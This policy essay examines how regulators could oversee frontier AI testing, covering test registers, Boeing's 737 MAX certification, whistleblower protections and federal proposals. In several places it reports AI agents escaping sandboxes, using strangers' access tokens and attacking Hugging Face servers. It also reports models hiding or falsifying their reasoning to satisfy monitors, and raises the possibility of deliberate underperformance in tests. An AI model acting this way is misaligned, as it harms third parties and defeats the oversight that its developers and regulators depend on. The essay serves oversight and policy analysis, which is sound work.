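A regulator reading this would see the dropped test, the shortened schedule and the moved threshold. The change to the threshold matters most, because 68% would have put Osprey 3 in the high-risk tier under the original rule. Larkfield may have had a good reason for it, such as finding that the trials were easier than intended, but the regulator could ask about it on March 10, with half the testing left. A system card might give only the new threshold and report that the model had passed.

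The entry also shows that staff made the software store writable a day before an agent got out, and that the company plans to release a different checkpoint from the one it tested. A similar record could have supplied some of the evidence that was missing in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex.

But Larkfield could have tried test A privately in February and set the threshold just above the score. It could also have registered only easy tests. The register wouldn't reveal a model that deliberately underperformed, or an escape that nobody noticed. A hash can prove that nobody edited the line about containment, but not that the sandbox was closed.

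### What Boeing didn't tell its regulator

Larkfield writes its entire entry itself. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, relies as heavily on Boeing, letting some of the company's employees check on its behalf that a design meets the rules. Gates (2021), in *Watchdog highlights ‘weaknesses’ in FAA oversight*, reports that about 1,500 Boeing employees did this work, while the FAA office overseeing them had 47 staff.

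The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. Two of the planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor set off MCAS, new flight-control software that repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down. The FAA relied on Boeing to identify significant changes from earlier models. Boeing did not identify MCAS as one, so the FAA did not focus on it.

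The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the committee's Democratic staff, gives the most detailed account of what Boeing held back. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and considered the result "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assume that pilots respond within four seconds. Four of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about the test, but investigators found no evidence that any of them told the agency, and no rule required Boeing to share it.

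In 2013, Boeing staff planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might mean more certification work and pilot training. One of the FAA's representatives at Boeing agreed. In March 2016, Boeing's managers approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power at low speeds. Hours later, the company asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The officials who agreed to the removal didn't know about the redesign, although the FAA's test pilots learned of it that summer.

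A register like the sample entry would have revealed some of this. Boeing cut 2,000 hours from its testing of the plane's electronics in 2012 to save money, and a record of planned tests could have shown the reduction. The register would also have listed the redesign as a change. The simulator result might still have gone unreported if only "significant" findings were required, because Boeing would have decided whether ten seconds was significant. An AI register should therefore include every result from a planned test, along with near misses, and the regulator should judge their importance.

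The FAA changed its approach after the crashes. When it recertified the plane in November 2020, it checked the design changes itself instead of delegating that work to Boeing, according to HSToday. Congress passed a law the next month to strengthen the agency's oversight. The Department of Transportation's inspector general made 14 recommendations, and the FAA accepted them all. Two were still open in mid-2026, including one to update the rule on adding new technology to older aircraft designs.

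A company can influence safety tests even when the regulator runs them. Staff of the Senate Commerce Committee found that during recertification of the 737 MAX, Boeing inappropriately influenced the FAA's simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure. An AI regulator that ran its own tests would likewise need to control the test conditions, including any advice from the developer on how to run the tests.

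The inspector general also found that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established certification process. This finding matters for AI registers because a developer could likewise fill in every required field and still leave the regulator with a poor understanding of the danger.

### Where the comparisons fail

AI tests change daily as testers pursue promising ways around safeguards, and a protocol shouldn't prevent that. But some tests can be fixed in advance. In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026), researchers registered a full protocol on March 25, 2026, for models that didn't yet exist, then ran it on six later releases, including GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Preregistration works for a standard set of questions, but probably not for two weeks of improvised attacks. If a register recorded every improvisation, the regulator would soon stop reading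 the changes. It may be better to let testers explore freely within a registered period and sandbox, and require prompt notice only for changes to thresholds, containment or stopping rules.

The model can also change during testing. A drug company tests the same molecule throughout a trial, but an AI developer may produce several checkpoints and release one that was far from finished when the tests began. A hash can identify each checkpoint, but someone has to confirm that the hash belongs to the model customers get. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) described secure hardware that could do this and estimated that it was one to four years from being ready.

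Entries can also reveal dangerous capabilities. Criminals as well as regulators would be interested in an entry stating that a model wrote working exploits for a named browser. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) explains how a company can publish a cryptographic commitment, a sealed statement that reveals nothing until the company opens it and that the company can't change in the meantime. Nobody can learn of a danger from a sealed entry, so the regulator would need the full text from the start, while the public would get the sealed version and a short summary. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest a similar split for records of major decisions, with a stated reason and time limit for anything the company withholds from the public.

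The biggest difference is that drug regulators have more leverage. A drug company that hides a serious reaction is hiding it from the agency that decides whether it can sell the drug. A frontier developer needs no such approval to release a model in the United States or Europe, although the EU AI Act lets the European Commission require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall one. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that one company could start publishing its decision records without waiting for a law, and it could do the same with a test register. But a developer that joined voluntarily could leave out its most dangerous tests, and officials would have no independent way to find out which were missing.

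## Employees as a source of warnings

If a developer leaves a dangerous test off a register, officials will probably hear about it only from an employee. Staff know when a manager ends a test early or decides that a bad result doesn't count, and they can read the logs that show an escape. OpenAI's staff, for example, knew about the agents' message board months before the public did.

In its analysis of an earlier version of SB 53, the California Senate Judiciary Committee saw a clear need to protect experts who warn of AI's risks, because AI models are complex and opaque and nobody oversees their development comprehensively. But people who know about a danger often don't report it, as happened with Boeing's simulator test of MCAS.

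### What keeps staff quiet

*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts the best-known case. In 2024, the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI and refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement promising never to criticise the company. Refusing put nearly $2 million of his vested equity at risk. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, but the law had offered him little protection.

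That June, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns. They added that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, while many of the risks they feared weren't illegal. This is still a problem for late-stage testing, because a company can restart a test two days after a serious compromise without clearly breaking any law.

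Employees can also face discipline or dismissal after raising a concern inside the company. In *OpenAI #8*, thezvi reports that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, says human resources gave him a formal warning for sending the board a memo about security after a major incident. According to *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings* (Berg, 2026), a former xAI engineer sued in California in June 2026, alleging that the company had fired him after he repeatedly raised safety and other concerns about its chatbot Grok. Companies usually give another reason for a dismissal, and employees can rarely prove the real one.

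### California's protections

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) forbids a frontier developer to use a contract or policy to stop a "covered employee" from making certain reports, or to retaliate against one who makes them. Covered employees are those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". They need reasonable cause to believe either that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has violated the bill's transparency rules. They can report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee with the authority to investigate or correct the problem.

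An older law, section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, protects all employees who report a suspected violation of the law to a government agency or a manager. An engineer who isn't a "covered employee" under SB 53 is therefore protected when reporting a breach of that act, but has no clear protection for reporting a danger that breaks no law.

It is unclear how many people count as covered employees. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, a broad reading could include anyone with some responsibility for information security, while a narrow one might include only part of the safety team. Contractors generally fall outside both laws, although developers rely on them to attack safeguards and run other safety tests. The laws don't protect outside evaluators either, including METR's researchers at Anthropic, who may have employee-like access.

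Large developers must also give covered employees a way to report anonymously inside the company. The company must give the person who made the report monthly updates on its investigation. Every quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any who are accused of wrongdoing. This could get a warning past a manager who wanted to ignore it. However, the Institute for Law & AI thinks companies will often be able to work out who wrote a report. That might take only a few minutes on a small testing team, and SB 53 doesn't explicitly forbid companies to try.

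An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. Once the employee shows that a protected report contributed to the dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report. A court can grant temporary relief while the case continues, and must consider whether other employees would be afraid to speak. These terms are fairly generous to employees, but the state's own penalty for retaliation is small, at up to $10,000 per violation, compared with up to $1 million for failing to report a critical safety incident.

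In June 2026, the main protections were still worded as the legislature passed them, according to the copy of the Labor Code in Counsel Stack, a legal database.

### A tester who sees an escape

Suppose a tester employed by a large developer in California sees a model escape its sandbox and reach the internet. Nobody is hurt, and managers decide to continue the test. The tester is very likely a covered employee, because their job is to assess this sort of risk.

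SB 53's incident-reporting rules mostly require actual harm, but its whistleblower rules also cover the risk of harm. An employee may therefore be free to report an escape before anyone is injured, even if the company has no duty to report it. The whistleblower rules also apply to any general-purpose model that a frontier developer is building, so an early checkpoint counts even if its training hasn't yet passed the compute threshold.

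The risk still has to reach SB 53's threshold for a catastrophe, more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The tester could reasonably believe that another escape might do that much harm if the model is very good at hacking and is running without safeguards, but probably not if a weak model has only downloaded a file. The Institute for Law & AI worries that this threshold will deter people from reporting, because nobody can precisely calculate the harm from a new kind of risk.

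The tester may also be able to report a violation of SB 53, which requires a large developer to follow its own safety framework. If the developer promised in its framework to stop a test after an escape, continuing would break the law. If it promised only to manage risks appropriately, continuing may not be a violation. The framework's wording could therefore determine whether employees can safely report that the test continued.

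| Recipient | Catastrophic danger, no law broken | Suspected violation of SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Manager | Protected | Protected |
| Attorney General | Protected | Protected |
| Cal OES | Not clearly protected | Protected under the older law |
| Federal agency, such as CAISSI | Protected | Protected |
| Member of Congress | Unclear | Unclear |
| Journalist | Not protected | Not protected |

An employee's letter to the state should go to the Attorney General, because the same letter to Cal OES would clearly be protected only if it described a violation of the law. A worried employee could easily choose the wrong office, since Cal OES is the more obvious place to report an escape. Even a protected letter may not get a response. The Institute for Law & AI notes that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene if the company hasn't broken a law.

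Writing to Congress is riskier because SB 53 doesn't define "federal authority", and the term may not include members of Congress. The older law protects people who give information about a violation to a public body that is conducting an inquiry, so it might help if a committee had already opened one. Otherwise, the tester would be safer writing to a federal agency.

Neither law expressly protects a disclosure to a journalist, even when people are in imminent danger. The developer could fire the tester for breaking a confidentiality agreement. If the tester had sent a copy to the Attorney General beforehand, only the report to the Attorney General would be protected.

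### The EU's channel

The tester could also write to the EU's AI Office, which accepts reports from people who work with companies that provide general-purpose models. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* lets them submit documents anonymously in any EU language and answer further questions through a secure inbox. The AI Office aims to give feedback on any follow-up within three months, or six in exceptional cases, according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*.

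The main change in 2026 came on August 2, when the EU's protections against retaliation began to cover reports about breaches of the AI Act. These protections are broader than California's. Koivula and Koch explain in a guide to the underlying directive that it covers contractors, suppliers, job applicants and former workers as well as employees. The directive also protects public disclosure in some situations, such as when the public interest is urgent.

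But the AI Whistleblower Initiative points out that the protections apply only to people whose contracts fall under EU law. The Californian tester could send a report to the AI Office in Brussels but would have to rely on the office to keep their identity secret. An EU-based colleague on the same project would be much better protected.

### The federal bill

Congress still hasn't passed a whistleblower law for AI companies. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in May 2025 with five co-sponsors from both parties. It would protect people who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, and has none of SB 53's numerical thresholds. Sayidali and colleagues note that federal employees have been protected under a similar standard for decades and that courts haven't read it as requiring a catastrophe.

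The bill would also protect a worker who sent the letter to Congress. According to Legisletter's *S. 1792*, it covers warnings to Congress, the Justice Department or a manager, and a worker who suffered retaliation could get their job back with double back pay. *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Senator Chuck Grassley's office, argues that restrictive severance and non-disclosure agreements now discourage staff from going to Congress. A worker who wrote to a journalist might still be unprotected.

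In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. In late September, Grassley tried to pass the original bill in the Senate by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. The original bill was still pending on November 5, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). The defence bill was also unfinished in mid-November, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). If neither passes before the new Congress meets in January, Grassley will have to reintroduce his proposal.

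### What employees disclosed in 2026

Employees spoke out often in 2026, but very little of what they said would have helped a regulator find a particular test. In September, the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon announced that he was leaving the industry and accused Anthropic and OpenAI of racing ahead irresponsibly. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* (2026) describes an unusually broad reaction in Congress, including from some Republicans. His warning had political force, but it was about the direction of the whole industry rather than any particular test.

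David Robinson, who resigned from OpenAI in October, had led the writing of the safety reports that the company publishes with major launches, including the system card for GPT-6 Astra, according to thezvi's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*. Robinson wrote that AI companies weren't being nearly careful enough, and that new rules would not suffice without a change of culture. Someone in his position would know what a system card left out, so a regulator could learn a lot from interviewing him.

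The broadest disclosure about tests came on November 24, when *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cited more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said that unreleased models had become difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests, and that the most advanced ones had sometimes hidden their reasoning or written a false version of it to satisfy monitors.

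The concern is evidently widespread, given the number of sources. But the article doesn't identify the tests or give the dates of the failures, so an official could learn little from it beyond which two companies to question. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic said that its responsibility began in training and it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security.

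Staff can also change a decision without going outside the company, as when OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised concerns. The public rarely hears when internal warnings fail, so it is hard to know how often they work.

### The researchers OpenAI fired

At the start of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. He wrote that OpenAI told him verbally it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR, without saying what he had done wrong. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, as quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026).

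Balesni said OpenAI had told him that he talked too much to outside safety organisations. He had been working with other companies on a commitment to keep models' reasoning open to monitoring. The Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported that, according to the researchers' letter, he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, an opinion piece by advocates for whistleblowers, Koch (2026) writes that Wang said she had accidentally opened an executive's email and reported it within minutes.

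OpenAI denied that the dismissals were related to raising concerns. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it said the three had violated clear policies on sensitive information, and that its investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what their letter described. It didn't say what the breach was. Geo News' *OpenAI says it has fired three researchers for violating sensitive information policy* (2026) reported that the researchers denied being the source of a September article in The Information about security concerns over OpenAI's latest model.

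An outsider can't tell who is right. OpenAI may have evidence about former employees that it doesn't want to publish. But even if Korbak's account is entirely accurate, SB 53 would offer him little protection for talking to METR, because outside evaluators aren't on the law's list of who can receive protected disclosures. He would have a better argument for protection over the concerns he says he had been raising for months about losing the ability to monitor models' reasoning, if he took them to managers and the concerns met the law's standard for danger.

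Whatever OpenAI's reasons, the dismissals could make embedded assessments less useful. Evaluators depend on staff to tell them which logs to request and which results look odd. After October, cautious employees might answer only the questions they are asked.

### Secrecy and its limits

Developers have good reasons to keep some test results secret. An employee who published a transcript of a model's escape might reveal a working attack on software that hospitals use. Details of training methods could help a rival or a foreign government build the same model with fewer safeguards. Employees can also be wrong. Someone who sees one alarming log may not know that another team has already fixed the problem, and an angry former employee may leave out facts that favor the company.

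The case for confidential reports to officials is strong. California exempts employees' reports from its public records law because disclosing them could threaten public safety, and officials must strongly consider trade secrets and security before sharing them with other parts of government. A developer can reasonably object to a leak to the press but has a much weaker case against a private letter to the Attorney General. Extending SB 53's protections to reports to Cal OES, Congress and outside evaluators would therefore do little harm to legitimate secrecy, as long as the recipients could protect what they received.

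Even with better laws, a regulator couldn't rely on employees to report every serious problem. An employee has to see the problem, recognise it and be willing to risk their career by reporting it. They might stay quiet because of a visa, a mortgage or unsold shares. No one outside the state government knows how often employees have used California's reporting channel. The Attorney General must publish anonymised, aggregated information about their reports every year, starting by January 2027.

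## Whether a warning would arrive in time to act

A warning from an employee, an evaluator or the company itself is useful only if someone can act on it before the harm happens. Somebody at the company has to notice the first sign and report it, and officials then have to assess the report and decide what to do. As a simple model, oversight works only if:

*time to notice + time to report + time to assess + time to decide < time from first sign to harm*

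The deadlines in the California, New York and EU rules limit only how long a company can take to report a problem. How quickly the company notices the problem depends on its monitoring, and none of these rules sets a deadline for officials to respond.

### Timing the OpenAI case

OpenAI's agents ran their first commands on one of Hugging Face's servers at 16:07 UTC on Saturday, July 11, according to OpenAI's timeline. Metz and Stone reported that the agents did much of the work within 13 hours. If a 72-hour reporting deadline had started with the attack, it would have expired on Tuesday, July 14, the day after the attack ended. OpenAI did not connect its agents to the attack until July 20, so even an immediate report at that point would have come a week after the attack ended.

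If California's 15-day reporting deadline ran from May 26, when agents reached the internet and an internal team noticed, a company that used all 15 days would have reported by June 10, a month before the attack.

| Clock starts | Days until the attack | Days left after a 72-hour report | Days left after a 15-day report |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 26, agents reach the internet | 46 | 43 | 31 |
| June 27, monitoring tool raises an alert | 14 | 11 | None, one day late |
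| July 5, staff find the software store compromised | 6 | 3 | None, nine days late |
| July 11, agents run commands at Hugging Face | 0 | None | None |

Moving the reporting trigger from July 11 to May 26 gives 46 more days of warning, while cutting the deadline from 15 days to 72 hours gives only 12, so the trigger matters much more in this case. The deadline becomes important if the company misses the first sign, because a report filed 15 days after the June alert would have arrived during the attack.

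Better monitoring would help OpenAI more than it would help the government. OpenAI estimates that its current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plenty of time for staff who can switch off a test, but very little for a government office, especially on a weekend. The June alert came on a Saturday, staff found the compromised store on a Sunday, and the attack began the following Saturday.

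### Whether anyone would have recognised the sign

May 26 stands out partly in hindsight, because of what happened in July. Much of the earlier activity looked odd rather than dangerous. One agent needed a missing protein database file and left other agents a note that read, "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" The agents built their first message board using login details that OpenAI had given them, without exploiting any flaw. An official could reasonably have read about this and taken no action.

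In more worrying activity that day, agents found six Hugging Face access tokens that users had accidentally exposed online, and used them to create a repository on the platform. They then set up a relay on Hugging Face's hosting service and sent internet requests through it. OpenAI has no evidence that this was connected to the July attack, and doesn't make clear whether the internal team saw it at the time. But even without knowing about the attack, a security official would have had reason to worry about agents using strangers' credentials on another company's platform.

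The report would also have needed to produce the right response. An official who read it in June would probably have asked OpenAI to fix the flaw in its software store. OpenAI fixed a flaw in early July, but agents were back on the internet within two days. To prevent the attack, officials would have had to ask for something stronger, such as cutting off the test environment's outside connections, which OpenAI initially did on July 20. A month was enough time for that, but only if the office had staff who understood containment and were willing to press the company.

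### How many reports a regulator would receive

A low trigger also brings many reports that lead nowhere. The best available figure for estimating the caseload is the 80-plus losses of control alleged in California's complaint. News accounts of the complaint don't give the period the allegations cover, so the estimate below assumes one year.

Suppose Meta and the five developers with CAISSI testing agreements each had 80 incidents a year. A regulator would receive 480 reports a year, or about nine a week. If each report took half a day to read and answer, and one in ten also needed two people for two weeks, the work would take about 9,600 hours a year, or five to six full-time staff.

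A lower trigger might produce ten times as many reports without adding any serious cases. The office would then receive more than 90 reports a week and need around 15 staff. This would be hard for CAISSI on $10 million a year, but a modestly larger budget would cover it. The staffing assumptions are guesses, so the estimate is good only for judging whether the job needs a dozen people or a thousand.

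False alarms are a bigger problem if each one stops a test. OpenAI says it has found no other incident as severe as the Hugging Face attack, so by its count only about one report in 80 would have concerned something that serious. A regulator that halted testing after every report would be wrong nearly every time, and companies would soon stop cooperating.

Officials should therefore respond to most reports by asking a question and keeping a record, because repeated reports are easier to interpret than a single one. With a low threshold for reporting, OpenAI would have reported the same software store on about May 26, June 27 and July 5. An official who saw the third report would have had good reason to call the company that day and ask why it planned to restart the tests.

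### Who can stop a test, a training run or a release

A developer can halt or delay its own work, and OpenAI did so repeatedly in 2026. It blocked the test behind the Hugging Face attack on July 20 and stopped training the research model on July 25. At the end of August it was still pausing some work and delaying Astra, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In September it again halted training and testing of its most advanced models after one escaped its test environment and reached the internet, Israel National News reported.

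Several of these interventions came only after something had gone wrong. OpenAI's handling of GPT-6.1 Astra is a better example of acting early. ABC News reported that the model had become much better at completing tasks, but that OpenAI delayed its release because researchers were worried about unauthorised behaviour.

The company also decides when to start again. In September, OpenAI said it would resume training "only when we are confident" that it had better safeguards and alignment. It named no outside body that had to agree. The same arrangement allowed staff to restart the cyber tests on July 7.

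A court can order a company to stop, and may issue a temporary order quickly in an emergency. But somebody has to sue and produce evidence. California filed its suit four months after the attack. A court is unlikely to hear of a dangerous test in progress unless an employee or a victim comes forward.

The European Commission can order a developer to restrict or recall a model. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, it can also ask for measures to reduce a risk after an evaluation raises serious concern. These powers might apply to a dangerous test, but the Act was written mainly for models on the European market, and an evaluation takes time.

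In the United States, Cal OES receives incident reports under SB 53, but that law doesn't give it the power to halt a test. CAISI can't block a release either. Its parent, the Commerce Department, did restrict two models in June, using a law written for exports.

### The June restrictions on Anthropic's models

On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence to give any foreign person access to Mythos 5 or Fable 5. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026), the requirement covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic said it couldn't block only foreign users at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone.

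*Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that the warning came from outside Anthropic: a researcher at Amazon had found what officials took to be a way past Fable 5's safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive passed the information on. Anthropic replied that the technique also worked on models that had been on the market for months. The seriousness of the problem is still disputed. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) notes that one security researcher who had seen the work called it defensive research.

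Commerce relied on a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. It also relied on a regulation that lets the department require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach foreign military intelligence.

Treating access to a model as an export was new. Export law has clear rules for sending someone a file, but a user who queries a hosted model never receives the model. Hoefer also objected that the government had set a precedent through an unpublished letter, without the public consultation that normally precedes a rule. No court ruled on the argument before the dispute ended. Commerce exempted selected partners from the Mythos 5 restrictions on June 26 and lifted the controls on both models on June 30 (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export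 restrictions*).

The limited release of GPT-5.6, by contrast, appears to have been a voluntary delay. Mondaq reports that an unnamed developer announced on June 26 that it had previewed its new models to the government and, at the government's request, would first release them to a "small group of trusted partners". The date and details match OpenAI's GPT-5.6. The developer called this a short-term step while it worked with the administration on the new executive order. Mondaq cites no legal order behind the request, but a company that had just watched Anthropic shut down two models might not have felt entirely free to refuse.

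The June episode shows that Washington can act fast once a warning reaches senior officials, but it is much less useful as an example of how to oversee tests. The controls restricted who could access a model, so they might not have stopped OpenAI's American staff from running a dangerous test on the company's own servers. They could even have kept foreign safety researchers away from the model they were supposed to be checking.

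### Amodei's proposals

On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive proposed that Congress create powers designed for this purpose. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, sets out five principles for a law. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) and Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) summarise the details:

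1. Developers would have to assess the risks of training a model and using it internally, as well as those of releasing it.
2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models, and the government could block unsafe ones.
3. Evaluators would work inside companies with employee-like access.
4. A developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build its successors.
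5. The government could block training or deployment if a model's capabilities passed set limits without matching improvements in safeguards.

In the timing model, embedded evaluators could reduce the time to notice, and a clear legal power could reduce the time to decide. The waiting period would give everyone more time to find problems before a model shaped the next one, but it would not have helped with the Hugging Face attack, because that happened during a test. The two summaries do not mention a duty to report a failed test promptly, which would probably have helped most in May.

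The proposal goes further than Anthropic's position in June, when its *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for the government to be able to block dangerous deployments. Amodei now wants it to be able to block training too. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI proposed a weaker system that month, in which the evaluator couldn't block deployment. By November 30, OpenAI's leaders also wanted companies to prove their safeguards before crossing new capability thresholds, according to *AI leaders beg* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026).

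Amodei would make the federal rules a minimum and let states go further. Companies would remain liable for harm even if they followed the rules. Anthropic has started some of this voluntarily, but its planned trial of a waiting period lasts only 14 days. It also postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Amodei said no security incident caused the delay.

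### The bills in Congress

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, have the most developed proposal for compulsory federal testing. Their *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025) would have the Energy Department test models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers would have to take part in the programme and hand over code, training data and model weights on request. A company that refused couldn't deploy its model and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

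The bill gives officials a great deal of information but little power to act on it. Developers have to take part in testing, but they could still release a model that did badly. In that case, the department would send the company a report and recommend containment measures. The bill defines "loss of control" broadly enough to cover the May escapes, but it uses the definition to guide testing and doesn't require companies to report such events.

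How far the bill covers internal work is disputed. It defines deployment as giving access to someone outside the developer's custody, and Kwon and Casper conclude that enforcement begins only at external release. The text seems somewhat stronger than that, because the daily fine also applies to a developer that refuses to participate or withholds materials, and a company can count as a developer once it takes steps to begin a training run.

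In September, the two senators pressed for a vote and wrote that "industry-led evaluations are not enough", according to Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. Other members had introduced or announced several more proposals by then. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) and Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, describe the main ones:

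| Proposal | Power to intervene | Main weakness for early warning |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (July) | Commerce could suspend or restrict development | Requires an "imminent catastrophic risk" |
| AI Kill Switch Act (July) | Homeland Security could order a shutdown in certain emergencies | Officials must already know of the emergency |
| Stop Rogue AI Act (September) | None, but NIST would write guidelines for controlling agents | Guidelines alone don't stop a test |
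| Senate negotiators' draft (September) | Government could block unsafe models | Would override state AI laws |
| Sanders and Casar's planned bill (September) | Permanent ban on superintelligence | Addresses what companies may build, not how they test it |

The FRONTIER Act comes closest to combining early reporting with a power to act. Its incident rules don't require that anyone be injured, but the threshold for using the suspension power is much higher. An official who learned in June that agents had reached the internet would have struggled to show that catastrophe was imminent. A lesser power, such as ordering a 72-hour pause of one test while officials asked questions, would suit this kind of evidence better, and mistakes would do less harm.

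Gold (2026) reported in *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* that senators were also preparing a disclosure bill that the Federal Trade Commission would enforce. None of these proposals had become law by early December.

### Opponents of federal powers

President Trump has called the idea that AI will take over the world a hoax, and argues that strict rules would damage the industry and help China. House Speaker Mike Johnson warned against smothering American innovation. Terry (2026) writes in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's November plan met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic.

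David Sacks, who now co-chairs the president's science and technology council, makes the most specific criticism. He calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would shape the rules to protect themselves from competition. VandeHei and Allen quote his main reason, that testing and auditing are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", while businesses with many small custom models can't. In August he had compared a similar idea to a "DMV for AI", after the American vehicle-licensing offices known for their queues. *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic* (2026), a Freedom Bunker article hostile to the company, quotes him as saying that models would wait in line for approval and that China would win.

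The argument about cost depends heavily on whom a law covers. SB 53's revenue threshold would exempt a start-up from most of the law's duties. The Hawley and Blumenthal bill has no such threshold, and its definition of a developer includes anyone who "substantially modifies" a very large model. A small firm that adapted a large open-weight model could therefore face the same daily fine as Google. Sacks's objection is a strong one against that wording. Exempting small firms also has a drawback, since their models can be dangerous too.

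His worry about queues applies mainly to approval before release. A duty to report that a model has escaped from a test doesn't put anyone in a queue, and neither does a power to pause one test. These measures wouldn't affect most small firms, which don't run cyber tests on frontier models with the safeguards off. An opponent of licensing could therefore consistently support both.

Some supporters of regulation also distrust the companies' motives. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* reports that Hawley objects to companies helping to write the rules and to proposals that would exempt them from antitrust law. Representative Greg Casar, who wants a ban on superintelligence, thinks Amodei's plan is too weak.

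The new Congress may be more receptive. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, notes that Democrats will have at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. They would need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, and 67 Senate votes and 290 House votes to override a veto. Wiblin thinks a strong standalone bill would struggle to win that many votes, but he sees signs of very large majorities for incident reporting and kill switches. These measures would be less ambitious than Amodei's plan, though a good reporting duty might provide more early warning than a power to block releases.

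### Whether reporting duties discourage companies from looking

A serious objection to a low reporting trigger is that a company can avoid reporting a problem by not finding it. California's suit strengthens this objection. Attorney General Rob Bonta used OpenAI's own count of incidents against the company when he announced the case, and lawyers at another developer might conclude that it is safer not to keep count.

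Hawley's separate liability plan could make this worse. It would let prosecutors charge companies that know their agents are capable of crimes and fail to build reasonable safeguards. Monitoring gives companies that knowledge, so unless the plan treated a deliberate failure to monitor at least as severely, it would give them a reason not to monitor.

Companies have their own reasons to look for incidents. OpenAI's agents broke into its own systems as well as Hugging Face's, and a developer that can't control its agents will have trouble using them for research. Victims and employees may also reveal what the company missed. But these pressures work best for serious incidents, and early warning depends on minor ones that a company could easily ignore.

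One reply is to require companies to look for problems, as OpenAI has proposed. A law could set a minimum standard for logs and alerts, and inspectors could check that the monitoring was switched on. A company that stayed ignorant by switching it off would then be breaking the law.

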